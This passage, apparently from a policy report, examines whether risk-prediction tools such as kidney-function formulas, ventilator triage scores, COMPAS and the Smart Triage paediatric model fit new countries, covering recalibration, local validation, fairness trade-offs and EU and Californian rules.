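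Researchers in several African countries checked these formulas by injecting people with iohexol, a substance the kidneys filter out, and measuring how fast it left the blood. Bukabau, Sumaili and colleagues (2018) did this with 93 people in Kinshasa for *Performance of glomerular filtration rate estimation equations in Congolese healthy adults*. The 2009 formula overestimated their GFR by an average of about 17 units with the race factor and about 2 without it. *Estimating Kidney Function in HIV-Infected Adults in Kenya*, a study of 99 people, also found that estimates improved without the factor.

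Dropping the race factor did not make the estimates accurate enough, however. Fabian, Kalyesubula and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement of kidney function in Malawi, South Africa, and Uganda*, analyzed measurements from 2,578 adults, of whom 19% had a GFR below 60. The 2009 formula without the race factor put only 7% of the adults below 60, and a race-free American formula from 2021 put only 5% below 60. The estimates came within 30% of the measured value for 65% and 60% of people, respectively, short of the 75% the researchers considered adequate for decisions about individual patients.

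They then fitted a new formula to their African data, but it did no better overall. Age, sex and creatinine together explained at most a quarter of the variation in GFR, so changing their weights could not make the estimate accurate. Formulas using cystatin C, another substance in the blood, worked better, but the test is more expensive and less widely available. Fabian and colleagues suggest that people in these countries may have less muscle than African Americans, among other differences. The category "Black" in American records did not describe the same bodies in Malawi. Even so, a review of research from 2008 to 2018 found that 39 of 94 African studies that used the 2009 formula had applied the American adjustment.

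In 2020, two US kidney organizations formed a task force, which recommended that all American laboratories adopt the race-free 2021 formula, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that the formula's developers had re-estimated the other weights because simply deleting the race factor would have made Black adults' kidneys look worse than they were. The new formula tends to give slightly high values for people who are not Black and low values for people who are, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney tests for people with diabetes.

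European health systems instead kept the 2009 formula and entered every patient as non-Black. Russel, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Changing from the CKD-EPI to the EKFC creatinine equation* that this formula is more accurate in mostly white populations. Swedish researchers and hospitals could hardly have used the race factor, because Sweden doesn't allow the collection of data on ethnicity. The main international guideline recommended the 2009 formula as the default in 2012, but since 2024 it has encouraged each region to use a validated formula that fits its own population.

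Better data settled part of this dispute by showing that the American factor was wrong in Kinshasa, but data can't settle whether a somewhat more accurate estimate justifies sorting patients by race in an American hospital. The practical effect of changing formulas also varies. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the formulas in 21,617 adults from six ethnic groups in Amsterdam. The 2021 formula modestly raised the number of people of African ancestry classified as having kidney disease but left estimates of heart risk almost unchanged. In Stockholm, Russel and colleagues found that moving to a newer European formula would lower the typical estimate by only five units but send 22% more people to a kidney specialist.

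### Who gets the last ventilator

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states had guidelines for deciding who got a ventilator when a hospital didn't have enough. Of the 26 state guidelines examined in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, 15 recommended the SOFA score, which adds up points for failing organs, so a higher score means a sicker patient. Eleven excluded some patients altogether, for example those with metastatic cancer or severe dementia, while three advised against such blanket exclusions.

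States that used the same score could still choose different patients. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* describes two state rules that use the SOFA organ-failure score. New York's 2015 rule sorts patients into three tiers by SOFA. Maryland's 2021 rule gives one to four points for SOFA and adds three if another illness is likely to kill the patient within a year, and patients with fewer points get higher priority. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator, and neither has a condition that rules them out. If the patient with the lower SOFA score also has an illness likely to be fatal within a year, that patient could come first in New York but second in Maryland.

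| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 7 | 13 |
| Another illness likely to be fatal within a year | Yes | No |
| New York | Tier 1 | Tier 3 |
| Maryland | 1 + 3 = 4 points | 3 points |

New York would give the ventilator to Anna, who is more likely to survive the crisis, while Maryland would give it to Ben, who probably has longer to live if he survives it. Even if a model predicted both patients' chances perfectly, the hospital would still need to know whether to prioritize surviving the crisis or living longer afterward.

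Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed this question in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021). People with severe disabilities had complained that no German law protected them if intensive care ran short. Doctors relied on professional guidelines that ranked patients by their chance of surviving the acute episode but counted other illnesses and "frailty" against them.

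The court accepted survival of the acute episode as a criterion, since it doesn't involve judging what a life is worth. It rejected long-term survival, because doctors would then regularly put people with a shorter life expectancy last, including people whose disability only seemed to shorten their lives. It noted that scoring scales can make decisions faster and more consistent, and did not reject them as such. But the guidelines referred to a frailty scale developed for another purpose. Many disabled people need help every day, so a doctor could easily rate them as frail even if they had a good chance of surviving the infection. The court ordered the legislature to act but left the method open.

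Parliament responded in December 2022 with a law for shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors normally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Doctors could not take a ventilator from one patient to give to another, whereas New York's guidelines allow a hospital to reassign one after a trial period, according to *Simulating crisis triage*.

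Maryland's three extra points would have conflicted with this law. SERP, the Singaporean score that predicted deaths so well in Seoul, probably would have too if a German hospital had used it to allocate intensive-care beds. Age improves SERP's predictions, but the German law required doctors to ignore age.

The law lasted less than three years. Doctors challenged it, and the constitutional court declared it void in a decision published in November 2025 (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2025). The court found that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practice their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it, because the matter belonged to the states. It did not decide whether the law's criteria were acceptable. The federal and state commissioners for people with disabilities stressed this point in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025) and asked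 the states to agree quickly on uniform rules.

The 2021 duty to protect disabled patients still stands, but the federal rules on how to do so no longer apply. A company that had adapted its software to the 2022 law would have to start again, possibly with sixteen sets of state rules, even though the patients and the accuracy of its predictions had not changed.

### A secret score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge may use a score that nobody in the courtroom can fully explain. Eric Loomis was charged in connection with a drive-by shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His presentence report included high risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose owner treated the weights as a trade secret. The trial judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison.

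Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that a score based on data about groups violated his right to an individualized sentence, and that the tool should not have considered his gender. The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It accepted the use of gender because including it made the predictions more accurate.

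The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat it as the deciding factor. Reports that include the scores must carry written warnings that

- the formula is secret;
- the scores describe groups, not individuals;
- some studies suggest that COMPAS may rate too many minority defendants as high-risk;
- its developers compared defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet finished validating the tool on people in Wisconsin; and
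- its developers had not designed it for sentencing.

The court thus allowed judges to consider a tool that had not been validated locally, as long as someone told them so. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case (2017) argued that warnings would probably not change how judges used the scores, since a judge who learns that a score may be wrong still doesn't know by how much or in which direction.

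European courts have been less willing to accept secrecy. SyRI was a Dutch system that linked records on taxes, benefits, debts and fines to flag people to investigate for possible welfare fraud. A court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind it in 2020, partly because the government would not disclose the risk model, so neither the court nor the people affected could check it. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about airline passenger records, the EU's Court of Justice warned that it might be impossible to know why opaque, self-learning software had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy. The court also required the staff who review such matches to use objective criteria.

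The EU limits automated decisions in criminal justice as well as in lending. A directive on police and criminal justice data generally forbids software alone from making seriously harmful decisions, unless a law allows them with safeguards that include human intervention. Loomis's sentence would probably have met this requirement because a judge chose it, but it would have been less likely to meet the demand for reasons.

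The two rulings contrast less sharply than they seem to, because the cases were different. Loomis had pleaded guilty and could contest his sentence on other grounds, while SyRI examined people who were not suspected of anything. The Dutch court also reviewed a whole law, not one sentence. Still, a vendor that won in Wisconsin by keeping its weights secret could lose in The Hague because of that secrecy. Yeung and Harkens argue that lawyers should work with developers from the beginning, because English public law already bears on choices that developers regard as technical, such as which records to use or what to call "high risk".

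### Why a fairness standard can fail abroad

A standard of fairness can work in one country but not in another, even when both agree on the tool's purpose, its inputs and the need for reasons. Suppose a tool gives everyone a risk of either 10% or 50%, and a court flags those at 50%. At home, groups A and B, with 1,000 people each, have the same base rate, but abroad, group B's is higher.

| | Home: each group | Abroad: group A | Abroad: group B |
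|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| People with a score of 50% | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Of these, have the outcome | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| People with a score of 10% | 750 | 750 | 500 |
| Of these, have the outcome | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| False alarms among people without the outcome | 125 / 800 = 16% | 16% | 250 / 700 = 36% |
| Missed among people with the outcome | 75 / 200 = 38% | 38% | 50 / 300 = 17% |

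The scores are perfectly calibrated everywhere. At home the error rates are also equal between the groups, so the vendor can truthfully promise both kinds of fairness there. Abroad, among people who would have come to court, members of group B are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as members of group A.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, shows that this follows from arithmetic. If p is a group's base rate, v the share of alarms that are right and m the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses, then

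false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

If v and m are the same in two groups but p is not, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless every alarm is right or the tool catches nobody. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores with many levels. A score can be both calibrated within each group and balanced in its errors across groups only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

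In the label shift that Asiaee and Aryan studied, the original tool keeps equal error rates in the new country but gives one group the wrong risk figures. If the court recalibrates the scores for each group, it corrects the figures, but a fixed threshold then produces unequal error rates. The court could make the error rates equal again by setting a separate threshold for each group, but it would then treat people with the same risk differently, which local law may forbid. More data would improve the estimates of the groups' base rates but would not make the rates equal.

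### Caste, religion and shared phones

An auditor checking a tool's errors must first decide which groups to compare. American audits usually start with race and sex, since American history and law made them the obvious categories. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 scholars and activists and examined how Indian institutions use algorithms. They found that caste and religion are central to discrimination in India, along with gender, class, disability and ethnicity. A tool could pass an American audit and still reject Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order, far more often than other people with the same prospects.

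Leaving caste out of the data would not prevent this, because an Indian surname, neighborhood or occupation often reveals it. A foreign developer who knows that an American postal code can stand in for race may not realize that a surname can stand in for caste.

The researchers also question whether Indian data accurately represent the people they are supposed to cover. About half the population had no internet access, mainly women, rural people and members of Indigenous communities. Women often share a phone with their family, so a lender's model may treat a husband's or son's calls as the woman's own, much as mobile-money records in Pakistan mixed up customers and shopkeepers. Users can also skew the data they contribute. On apps for reporting places where women felt unsafe, middle-class users tended to mark areas where Dalits, Muslims or slum residents lived, which could bring more police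 there.

India's constitution also allows quotas, known as reservations, in public jobs and education as a remedy for the historical oppression of certain castes and tribes. A developer who equalizes error rates, or removes caste from the data to treat everyone alike, may therefore build a tool that falls short of an Indian institution's duties. Formal fairness also does little for someone who can't find out that software refused them or has nowhere to complain. Sambasivan and colleagues consider this problem as serious as the choice of metric. Their evidence comes from interviews and documented cases, so it identifies problems to look for in India but doesn't measure how often they occur.

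### Should local norms always win?

If purposes, inputs, priorities and fairness all depend on place, there are good reasons for a tool to follow the norms of whoever uses it. Local people have to live with the decisions, can vote out those who set the rules, and usually know better than a foreign vendor what their records mean. The kidney formulas are an example of outsiders getting it wrong.

But local practice can be unjust. Suppose judges in some district jail 60% of defendants from a low caste and 20% of others with the same records and charges. An imported tool that ignored caste would give both groups the same risk scores, and judges who followed it would treat them more equally. If a developer adapted the tool to local norms by training it on past detention decisions, it would copy the judges' prejudice. The imported tool can also be unfair if police arrest members of one caste more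 often, because they will then have longer records and higher scores, but it can still be better than the practice it replaces.

It is also often unclear whose norms count as local. In Germany, the doctors who wrote the triage guidelines, the disabled people who challenged them and the doctors who later got the law overturned were all local. In Mexico's dispute over mandatory detention, the constitution conflicts with a treaty that Mexico accepted.

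One reply is that human rights set a minimum, and each country may make its own choices above it. A state that joins a human rights treaty agrees to limits on its later choices, so a court that applies the treaty is not imposing a foreign rule. The German constitutional court took this view of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2021. It used the convention to interpret the German constitution, found that the two offered similar protection, and still let parliament decide how to provide it.

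Critics have long doubted that this minimum is as universal as its defenders believe. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association warned the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights against stating only the values of Western Europe and America. Mutua (2001), in *Savages, Victims, and Saviors*, argues that human rights campaigns cast non-Western states as savages and Western institutions as rescuers. Someone who exports a risk score in the name of fairness could easily fall into the rescuer's role. Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, answers a related argument by showing that Asian traditions also contain defenses of tolerance and freedom. He adds that governments claiming to speak for a whole culture often silence its dissenters.

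In *The Twilight of Human Rights Law*, Posner (2014) makes the more practical objection that treaties list so many rights, in such vague terms, that a government can defend almost any trade-off between them. This is a weakness when a hospital has to write a rule, because a ban on discrimination does not settle whether to use New York's tiers, a lottery or first come, first served. But vague rules can still exclude some options. The United States has signed but not ratified the disability convention, yet federal civil-rights officials reviewed Alabama's 2010 ventilator guidelines over alleged discrimination by intellectual disability and age. The state's later version uses only clinical considerations, according to *No protocol and no liability*.

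## Can a tool be adapted to a new place, and who must show that it fits?

People may accept a tool's purpose but find that its numbers are wrong for them. A court or hospital can then adapt the tool instead of rejecting it, with changes that range from moving a threshold to building a new model. The cost depends mostly on how many local cases someone has to follow until the outcome is known.

### Five options in order of cost

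| Option | What changes | Local data needed | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tool unchanged | Nothing | Outcomes, to test it | Nothing, but it may work if only the mix of cases differs (covariate shift) |
| Move the thresholds | The scores at which staff act | Scores alone, to fill a fixed number of places; outcomes, to catch a given share of cases | A mismatch between the scores and local staff, beds or tolerance for errors |
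| Recalibrate | The risk figure attached to each score | The local base rate; outcomes at every level of risk for a fuller correction | A label shift, or predictions that are too extreme |
| Refit | The weight of every input | Enough outcomes to estimate each weight | A concept shift that the existing inputs can capture |
| Rebuild | The inputs, the outcome or both | Newly collected records | Missing inputs, or an outcome that means something else locally |

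The hypothetical court described at the start could lower its threshold to a score of 20%, or recalibrate the scores and keep the threshold at 30%. Either way it would act on the same 65 defendants, but only recalibration would give its judges correct risk figures. In Bernalillo County, the PSA's points for youth barely predicted new arrests. Neither change would fix that error, because the tool would have to give youth a different weight. A judge in Morelos who worries about threats to witnesses needs a tool built to predict those threats.

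A common rule of thumb is to test a model on 100 to 200 people in the rarer outcome group. If 5% of patients have the outcome, a hospital must follow 2,000 to 4,000 patients to find that many. An older rule for fitting a model is to have ten people with the outcome for each input, but statisticians have criticized it as too crude. A hospital that refits a model also needs further cases to test it. Refitting with too few cases can make predictions worse, so a hospital should usually start with the smallest change that corrects the error it has found.

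### Smart Triage in two Kenyan hospitals

Smart Triage is a model for deciding which sick children a hospital should see first. Researchers built it at a public hospital in Jinja, Uganda. A nurse enters nine facts on a tablet: the child's age, heart rate, temperature, arm circumference and blood oxygen, whether the child is pale, swollen or struggling to breathe, and whether the parent is concerned. The model classifies children with a predicted risk of 40% or more as emergencies, those at 8% or less as non-urgent, and the rest as priority cases.

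Kigo, Kamau and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model for use in resource limited facilities*, tested the model on 5,003 children at two Kenyan hospitals, Mbagathi and Kiambu.

| | Mbagathi | Kiambu |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 2,539 | 2,464 |
| Had the outcome | 226 (8.9%) | 112 (4.5%) |
| AUC | 0.826 | 0.784 |
| Intercept before recalibration | −32.888 | −32.888 |
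| Intercept after recalibration | −34.393 | −34.201 |
| Effect on every child's odds | × 0.22 | × 0.27 |
| Exact equivalent of the 40% threshold | 13% | 15% |
| New emergency threshold the researchers chose | 13.0% | 10.8% |

The model ranked children well in both hospitals, but its predicted risks were far too high. Kigo and colleagues attribute this to two differences from Jinja. Both hospitals admitted fewer children, and fewer children were pale. Pallor is a sign of anemia, which malaria often causes, and malaria spreads around Jinja but not around the two Kenyan hospitals.

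To correct the risks, the researchers changed only the intercept, the fixed number at the start of the formula. The model adds up points to get the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk:

log-odds = intercept + 0.819 × temperature + 1.793 if the parent is concerned + seven other terms

If nothing else differs, a child whose parent is concerned has e^1.793, or about six, times the odds of a child whose parent is not. At Mbagathi, the new intercept is lower by 1.505, which multiplies every child's odds by e^−1.505, or about 0.22. A risk of 40% means odds of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667. Multiplying by 0.22 gives new odds of 0.148, which is a risk of 0.148 / 1.148, or about 13%.

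Recalibration subtracts the same 1.505 from every child's log-odds, so the children's ranking doesn't change and the AUC stays at 0.826. If the hospital converts its thresholds in the same way, every child also stays in the same category. Recalibration therefore doesn't help a nurse who only wants to know whom to see next. It matters when someone reads the figure as a real risk, or when the hospital changes the model but forgets to convert the thresholds. If Mbagathi had recalibrated the model and kept its 40% threshold, it would have treated as emergencies only children whose original predicted risk was at least 75%.

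The researchers did not convert every threshold exactly. At Mbagathi, the equivalent of the 8% threshold would have been about 1.9%, but they chose 2.6%. The non-urgent group grew from 1,049 children to 1,331, and the number of those children who had the outcome rose from 17 to 23. At Kiambu, the lower emergency threshold raised the number of emergencies from 135 to 210, and the number of the 112 children with the outcome who were in that group rose from 41 to 51. These changes came entirely from the choice of thresholds, not from recalibration.

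A new intercept was enough at Kiambu but not at Mbagathi, where the calibration slope was 0.72. A slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, even when the average is right. A fuller recalibration would multiply each child's log-odds by about 0.72 before adjusting the intercept. A tenfold difference in odds between two children would then shrink to about fivefold, but their order would stay the same.

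### An outcome that doctors decide

Smart Triage predicts whether a child will stay in the hospital for more than 24 hours, die soon after arriving, or have to return or go to another hospital within two days. The doctors who decided on admission were not on the study team, and researchers phoned families a week later to find children who had got worse at home.

Even so, the model mostly predicts admission. *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group* (Zhang, Wiens and colleagues, 2024) later tested it on 11,595 children under five at these two hospitals and three in Uganda. Of the 1,037 children with the outcome, 979 had stayed in the hospital for at least a day. Only 50 children in the study died, and doctors had not admitted 23 of them. A high AUC therefore shows that the model's predictions largely match local doctors' admission decisions, but it is much weaker evidence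 that the model identifies the children most likely to die.

This also limits what recalibration can achieve. Kiambu admitted about half the share of children that Mbagathi did. Its lower risk figures are correct if its children were healthier, but if it admitted fewer only because it had fewer free beds, recalibration would assign a lower risk to equally sick children. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need an outcome that depends less on beds, such as death or a measured lack of oxygen, and many more children, because these outcomes are rarer than admission.

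The tests also left out children who needed treatment within 15 minutes and everyone who came at night or on a weekend. Kigo and colleagues note that sicker patients are more likely to be admitted at night.

### Newborns needed a different model

Zhang and colleagues found an AUC of 0.81 for all children under five, but only 0.62 for the 404 babies under one month old. The outcome occurred in 2.5% of all under-fives whom the model classed as non-urgent, compared with 18.7% of newborns classed that way. Newborns made up only 3.5% of the sample, so the model's poor performance on them had little effect on the overall AUC. Ewert had raised the same concern about Indigenous prisoners, who were also a minority in the data behind the tools.

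The researchers then adapted the model for newborns one step at a time, adding babies from the original Jinja data. A new intercept improved the risk figures a little, and correcting the slope made them accurate on average. Neither step can change how the model ranks patients by risk, so the AUC stayed at 0.66. It rose to 0.83 only when they refitted the weights of all nine inputs. With new thresholds of 13% and 41%, the refitted model put 9% of the babies who had the outcome in the non-urgent group, compared with 32% for the original model.

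A hospital should still be cautious about the new weights. Swelling raised a child's predicted risk in the original model but sharply lowers it in the newborn model. This makes little medical sense and may have happened because few of the babies had swelling. Only 132 of the 483 babies had the outcome, and the researchers tested the new model by repeatedly setting aside part of the same data. They say the model needs testing on other newborns before wider use.

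### Silent trials

A hospital can test a tool on its current patients before anyone relies on it. In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software scores patients as they arrive, but staff don't see the results. Researchers later compare the scores with what happened. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to the heart services, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them.

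A silent trial can show whether an input will be available when a nurse needs it and whether the software responds in time, which old records can't. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends checking both, along with calibration, results for subgroups and how often patients fall outside the group the model was designed for. A silent trial in Vietnam might have caught the hemoglobin values that someone had apparently entered in the wrong unit. British researchers used shadow mode to choose the settings for software that looks for signs of lung cancer, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

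Since nobody acts on the scores in a silent trial, it can't show how staff will respond to them. In the Thai eye clinics, a silent trial could have shown how many photographs the system rejected, but not how many patients would fail to travel to a specialist. In a court, it also wouldn't solve the selective labels problem. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in health care and little agreement on what to call them or what to report. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's statement that its tool "passed a silent trial" without details of the trial.

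### Why a tool is never validated for good

The results of even a good local test may not hold for long. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that nobody can establish once and for all that a model is valid, because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and over time.

A test of a model predicting deaths from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries shows how much places differ. The average AUC was 0.77, but in a new group it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths in a new group could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted. A new hospital could therefore have learned little from the average about whether the model would overestimate or underestimate its patients' risk.

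One example concerning measurement is a model that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with similar age, weight and pain whose X-rays came from the same kind of scanner and had the same priority, the AUC fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from how the hospital handled its patients, which might differ at another hospital.

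A tool's accuracy can also change over time. EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in the hospital after heart surgery. Over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, so the predictions went from about 1.4 times the true rate to 2.7 times. The AUC, which measures how well the tool ranks patients by risk, moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would not have noticed the growing error.

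Monitoring becomes harder once staff act on the scores. Koepke and Robinson warned that reminders and similar help can make a court's tool overestimate risk. Smart Triage could instead look more accurate than it is, because a doctor who sees the word "emergency" may admit a child who would otherwise have gone home, and the admission then counts as a correct prediction. One solution is to hide the scores for a randomly chosen group, as Dane County did with its PSA reports, although a hospital may be unwilling to do this with sick children.

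Refitting a model to newer records can also add errors. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed a police modeler whose department had few reports of human trafficking. After a tip, officers investigated car washes and found cases there. The model then predicted trafficking wherever there was a car wash. Regular updates would have kept the model consistent with the department's records, but its predictions would mostly have reflected where officers had already looked.

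Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results from dozens of places would be reassuring, but they still recommend a local test before use. This standard seems possible to meet, even though no amount of testing can guarantee how a tool will work tomorrow. They object mainly to the word "validated", which, as *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* also warns, people may mistake for approval. A buyer learns more from a statement of where and when someone tested a tool, on how many people, and what they found than from that word.

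### The burden of proof under the EU AI Act

Someone has to pay for these tests and take responsibility for the results. In Ewert's case, Canada's Supreme Court held that the prison service, as the user, had to take reasonable steps to check its tools. The EU AI Act places most of the burden on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name.

Article 10(4) covers the data used to train and test such a system, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page gives its text as of July 2026. As far as the system's purpose requires, the data must take into account the particular features of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it. For example, age patterns in a region would be geographical, the difference between an emergency department and an intensive care unit could be functional, and borrowers'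 repayment habits would be behavioral.

Article 42(1) makes compliance easier for companies. According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, the law presumes that a system meets Article 10(4) if the company has trained and tested it on data reflecting the intended setting. A Spanish company that trains and tests a credit model on Spanish borrowers can therefore rely on the presumption in Spain. To sell the model for use in Romania, it would have to add Romanian data or show in some other way that its data take Romanian conditions into account. Read literally, the article wouldn't extend the presumption to a model trained on Spanish borrowers and only tested on Romanian ones, but a successful test could still be good evidence of compliance.

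The presumption depends on where the data came from, while other parts of the act cover how well the model predicts. The two articles don't define how local a setting must be. A company could describe its market as "European hospitals" and collect data from five large ones. The data might then meet the rule even though the model doesn't suit the patients at a small rural hospital.

Users have duties too. Before the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's *Article 26* required users to monitor a system and, if they controlled the input data, to make sure it was relevant and representative. If they had reason to think the system posed a serious risk, they had to stop using it and inform the provider. The article didn't expressly require local validation before launch.

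These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them.

| Systems | Date from which the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for credit and law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
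| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2030 |

The first two dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the last from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Under these dates, a court that installs an older system now could use it for more than three years before the act's deadline. The amendment also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring after sale. Providers will still need a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance on it by September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

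### California makes the user test the tool

The California Legislature's *SB 36* (2019) makes the local agency that scores defendants responsible for showing that its pretrial tool works there. The agency must validate the tool at least every three years on its own most recent data, or on data from a similar place in California if it has none. The validation must measure accuracy and any bias by gender, race or ethnicity. The agency must also publish the results and the weight given to each item, so it couldn't adopt a tool like COMPAS while the vendor kept the weights secret.

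SB 36 is stricter than the EU rule about where the evidence comes from, since a test from Ohio or Virginia doesn't count. But it sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't say what an agency must do after a poor result. It also allows an agency to start using a tool before testing it locally, so any errors in the first years would harm defendants. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?*, a guide from the US Justice Department, warns that an agency that hasn't tested a tool locally may misuse it if its developers studied very different people.

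The first round of tests showed how hard the law is to follow. The Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) could use only 23,353 of 134,253 assessed bookings, because researchers needed people who had been released and whose cases had ended. They required more than 200 such bookings for a basic test, and eight of the 15 county projects had too few. Modoc, a rural county, made 226 assessments but had only four usable cases. At that pace it would need about sixty years to reach 200, although the pandemic had slowed the courts and many cases were still open.

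The Judicial Council instead combined counties that used the same tool. Of the 835 usable cases for the tool Modoc used, 725 came from Ventura, a much larger county on the southern coast. The good overall result mostly reflects Ventura, and Modoc's four cases are too few to show whether it holds there.

Sonoma, a larger county, still had too little data to answer every question the law raises. Its second test, reported in the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2023), had 1,761 usable cases from 5,240 assessments. The AUC for missed hearings was 0.725, better than in San Francisco. But only some 120 of the defendants, about 7%, were Black, too few for the council to test the tool separately for them.

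### The places that can least afford a test

In late 2016, Veale and colleagues interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for governments in five countries. One, who led data analysis at a European tax agency, worried that a large supplier was selling models trained elsewhere to a poorer European country. The official expected the models to fit that country's tax problems poorly, and the buyer seemed unwilling to pay for staff who could understand the models, let alone change them. This is one person's secondhand account of an unnamed country, and it doesn't show that the models failed, but it describes a buyer that would have had difficulty finding out whether they had.

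Veale and colleagues explain why such sales are likely. A rich or densely populated region can risk money on a new system because the possible savings are large. Smaller and poorer organizations import what others have built but often can't import the expertise that goes with it. A developer of crime-prediction maps told them that other police precincts sometimes assigned someone unqualified to check the maps.

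Having too few cases is a separate obstacle. Modoc is in a rich state but doesn't have enough outcomes for a test. A poor country may have plenty of patients or defendants but no usable records of what happened to them. At the Kenyan hospitals, the researchers hired study nurses and timekeepers, supplied tablets with oxygen sensors and phoned families after a week. They enrolled children for more than a year and a half, and at Kiambu they found 112 with the outcome, just above the usual minimum for a test. Few county hospitals could repeat this every three years. Even in California, Yolo County hired a consultancy, RDA Consulting, for its study, *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* (2024).

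Making the vendor pay would spread the cost over many buyers, and the vendor already has the staff. But the vendor benefits from a favorable result, and it can't follow up patients or defendants without local help. It might also stop selling in small markets. Similar hospitals could instead pool their records, provided that they report results for each hospital and don't let the largest one determine the average. Kigo and colleagues suggest that a hospital could more cheaply estimate the right intercept from facts it already knows, such as its admission rate or the local level of malaria. Nobody has yet shown that this works for Smart Triage.

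A strict rule against untested tools would also have drawbacks. Kigo and colleagues write that hospitals without triage often see children in order of arrival. At Mbagathi, the unadapted model put 18% of children in the emergency group, and that group included 60% of those who went on to have the outcome. Seeing them first would probably have been better than seeing children in order of arrival, even though their risk figures were wrong. A hospital in this position could reasonably start by using the model only to order the queue, with a nurse free to overrule it and a separate procedure for newborns, while the hospital collects data on outcomes. A court that plans to jail everyone above a 40% risk has a much weaker case for using a tool before testing it, because the court relies on the risk figure itself and a mistake can put someone in jail for weeks.

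## Does one general-purpose AI model serve every country equally well?

Smart Triage uses nine facts about a child to estimate one risk, so a hospital can test it on a few thousand children and correct it by changing a single number. A large language model has no such number to adjust. Its developers train it on a vast amount of text to reply to whatever a person types. That request, called a prompt, sets the task, so the same model can advise a defendant in Morelos on bail, a shopkeeper in Lima on a loan and a mother in Nairobi on her baby's cough.

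A general-purpose model lacks most parts of a decision tool until someone writes the prompt. That person decides which outcome matters, which facts the model receives and how serious a problem must be before the model should flag it. A clinic can adapt the model by pasting its own guidelines into the prompt, without waiting for data on local outcomes. But a local validation then covers only that prompt and task, and the developer may replace the model within months.

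One advantage of a language model over a fixed score is that its training text includes laws and medical advice from many countries, so it can in principle answer each user by the right rules. To do this, it needs accurate information about the local rules, some way to tell which country a question concerns, and safeguards that work in the local language.

### Knowledge of local law and medicine

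*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, has a separate category for questions whose correct answers vary by place, such as those about legal ages, prescription rules and deadlines for lawsuits. For example, a model can't answer "how long do I have to sue?" without knowing where the user lives.

An average score on a law exam would hide this kind of mistake, so *CrossLex* (2026) covers 55 legal issues under Chinese, Californian and German law and includes wrong answers designed to catch typical errors, such as applying another jurisdiction's rule. *Place Matters* (2025) compares how often models invent legal references for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. All three cities have laws in English, and the researchers suspected that differences would be larger among places whose languages have less text online.

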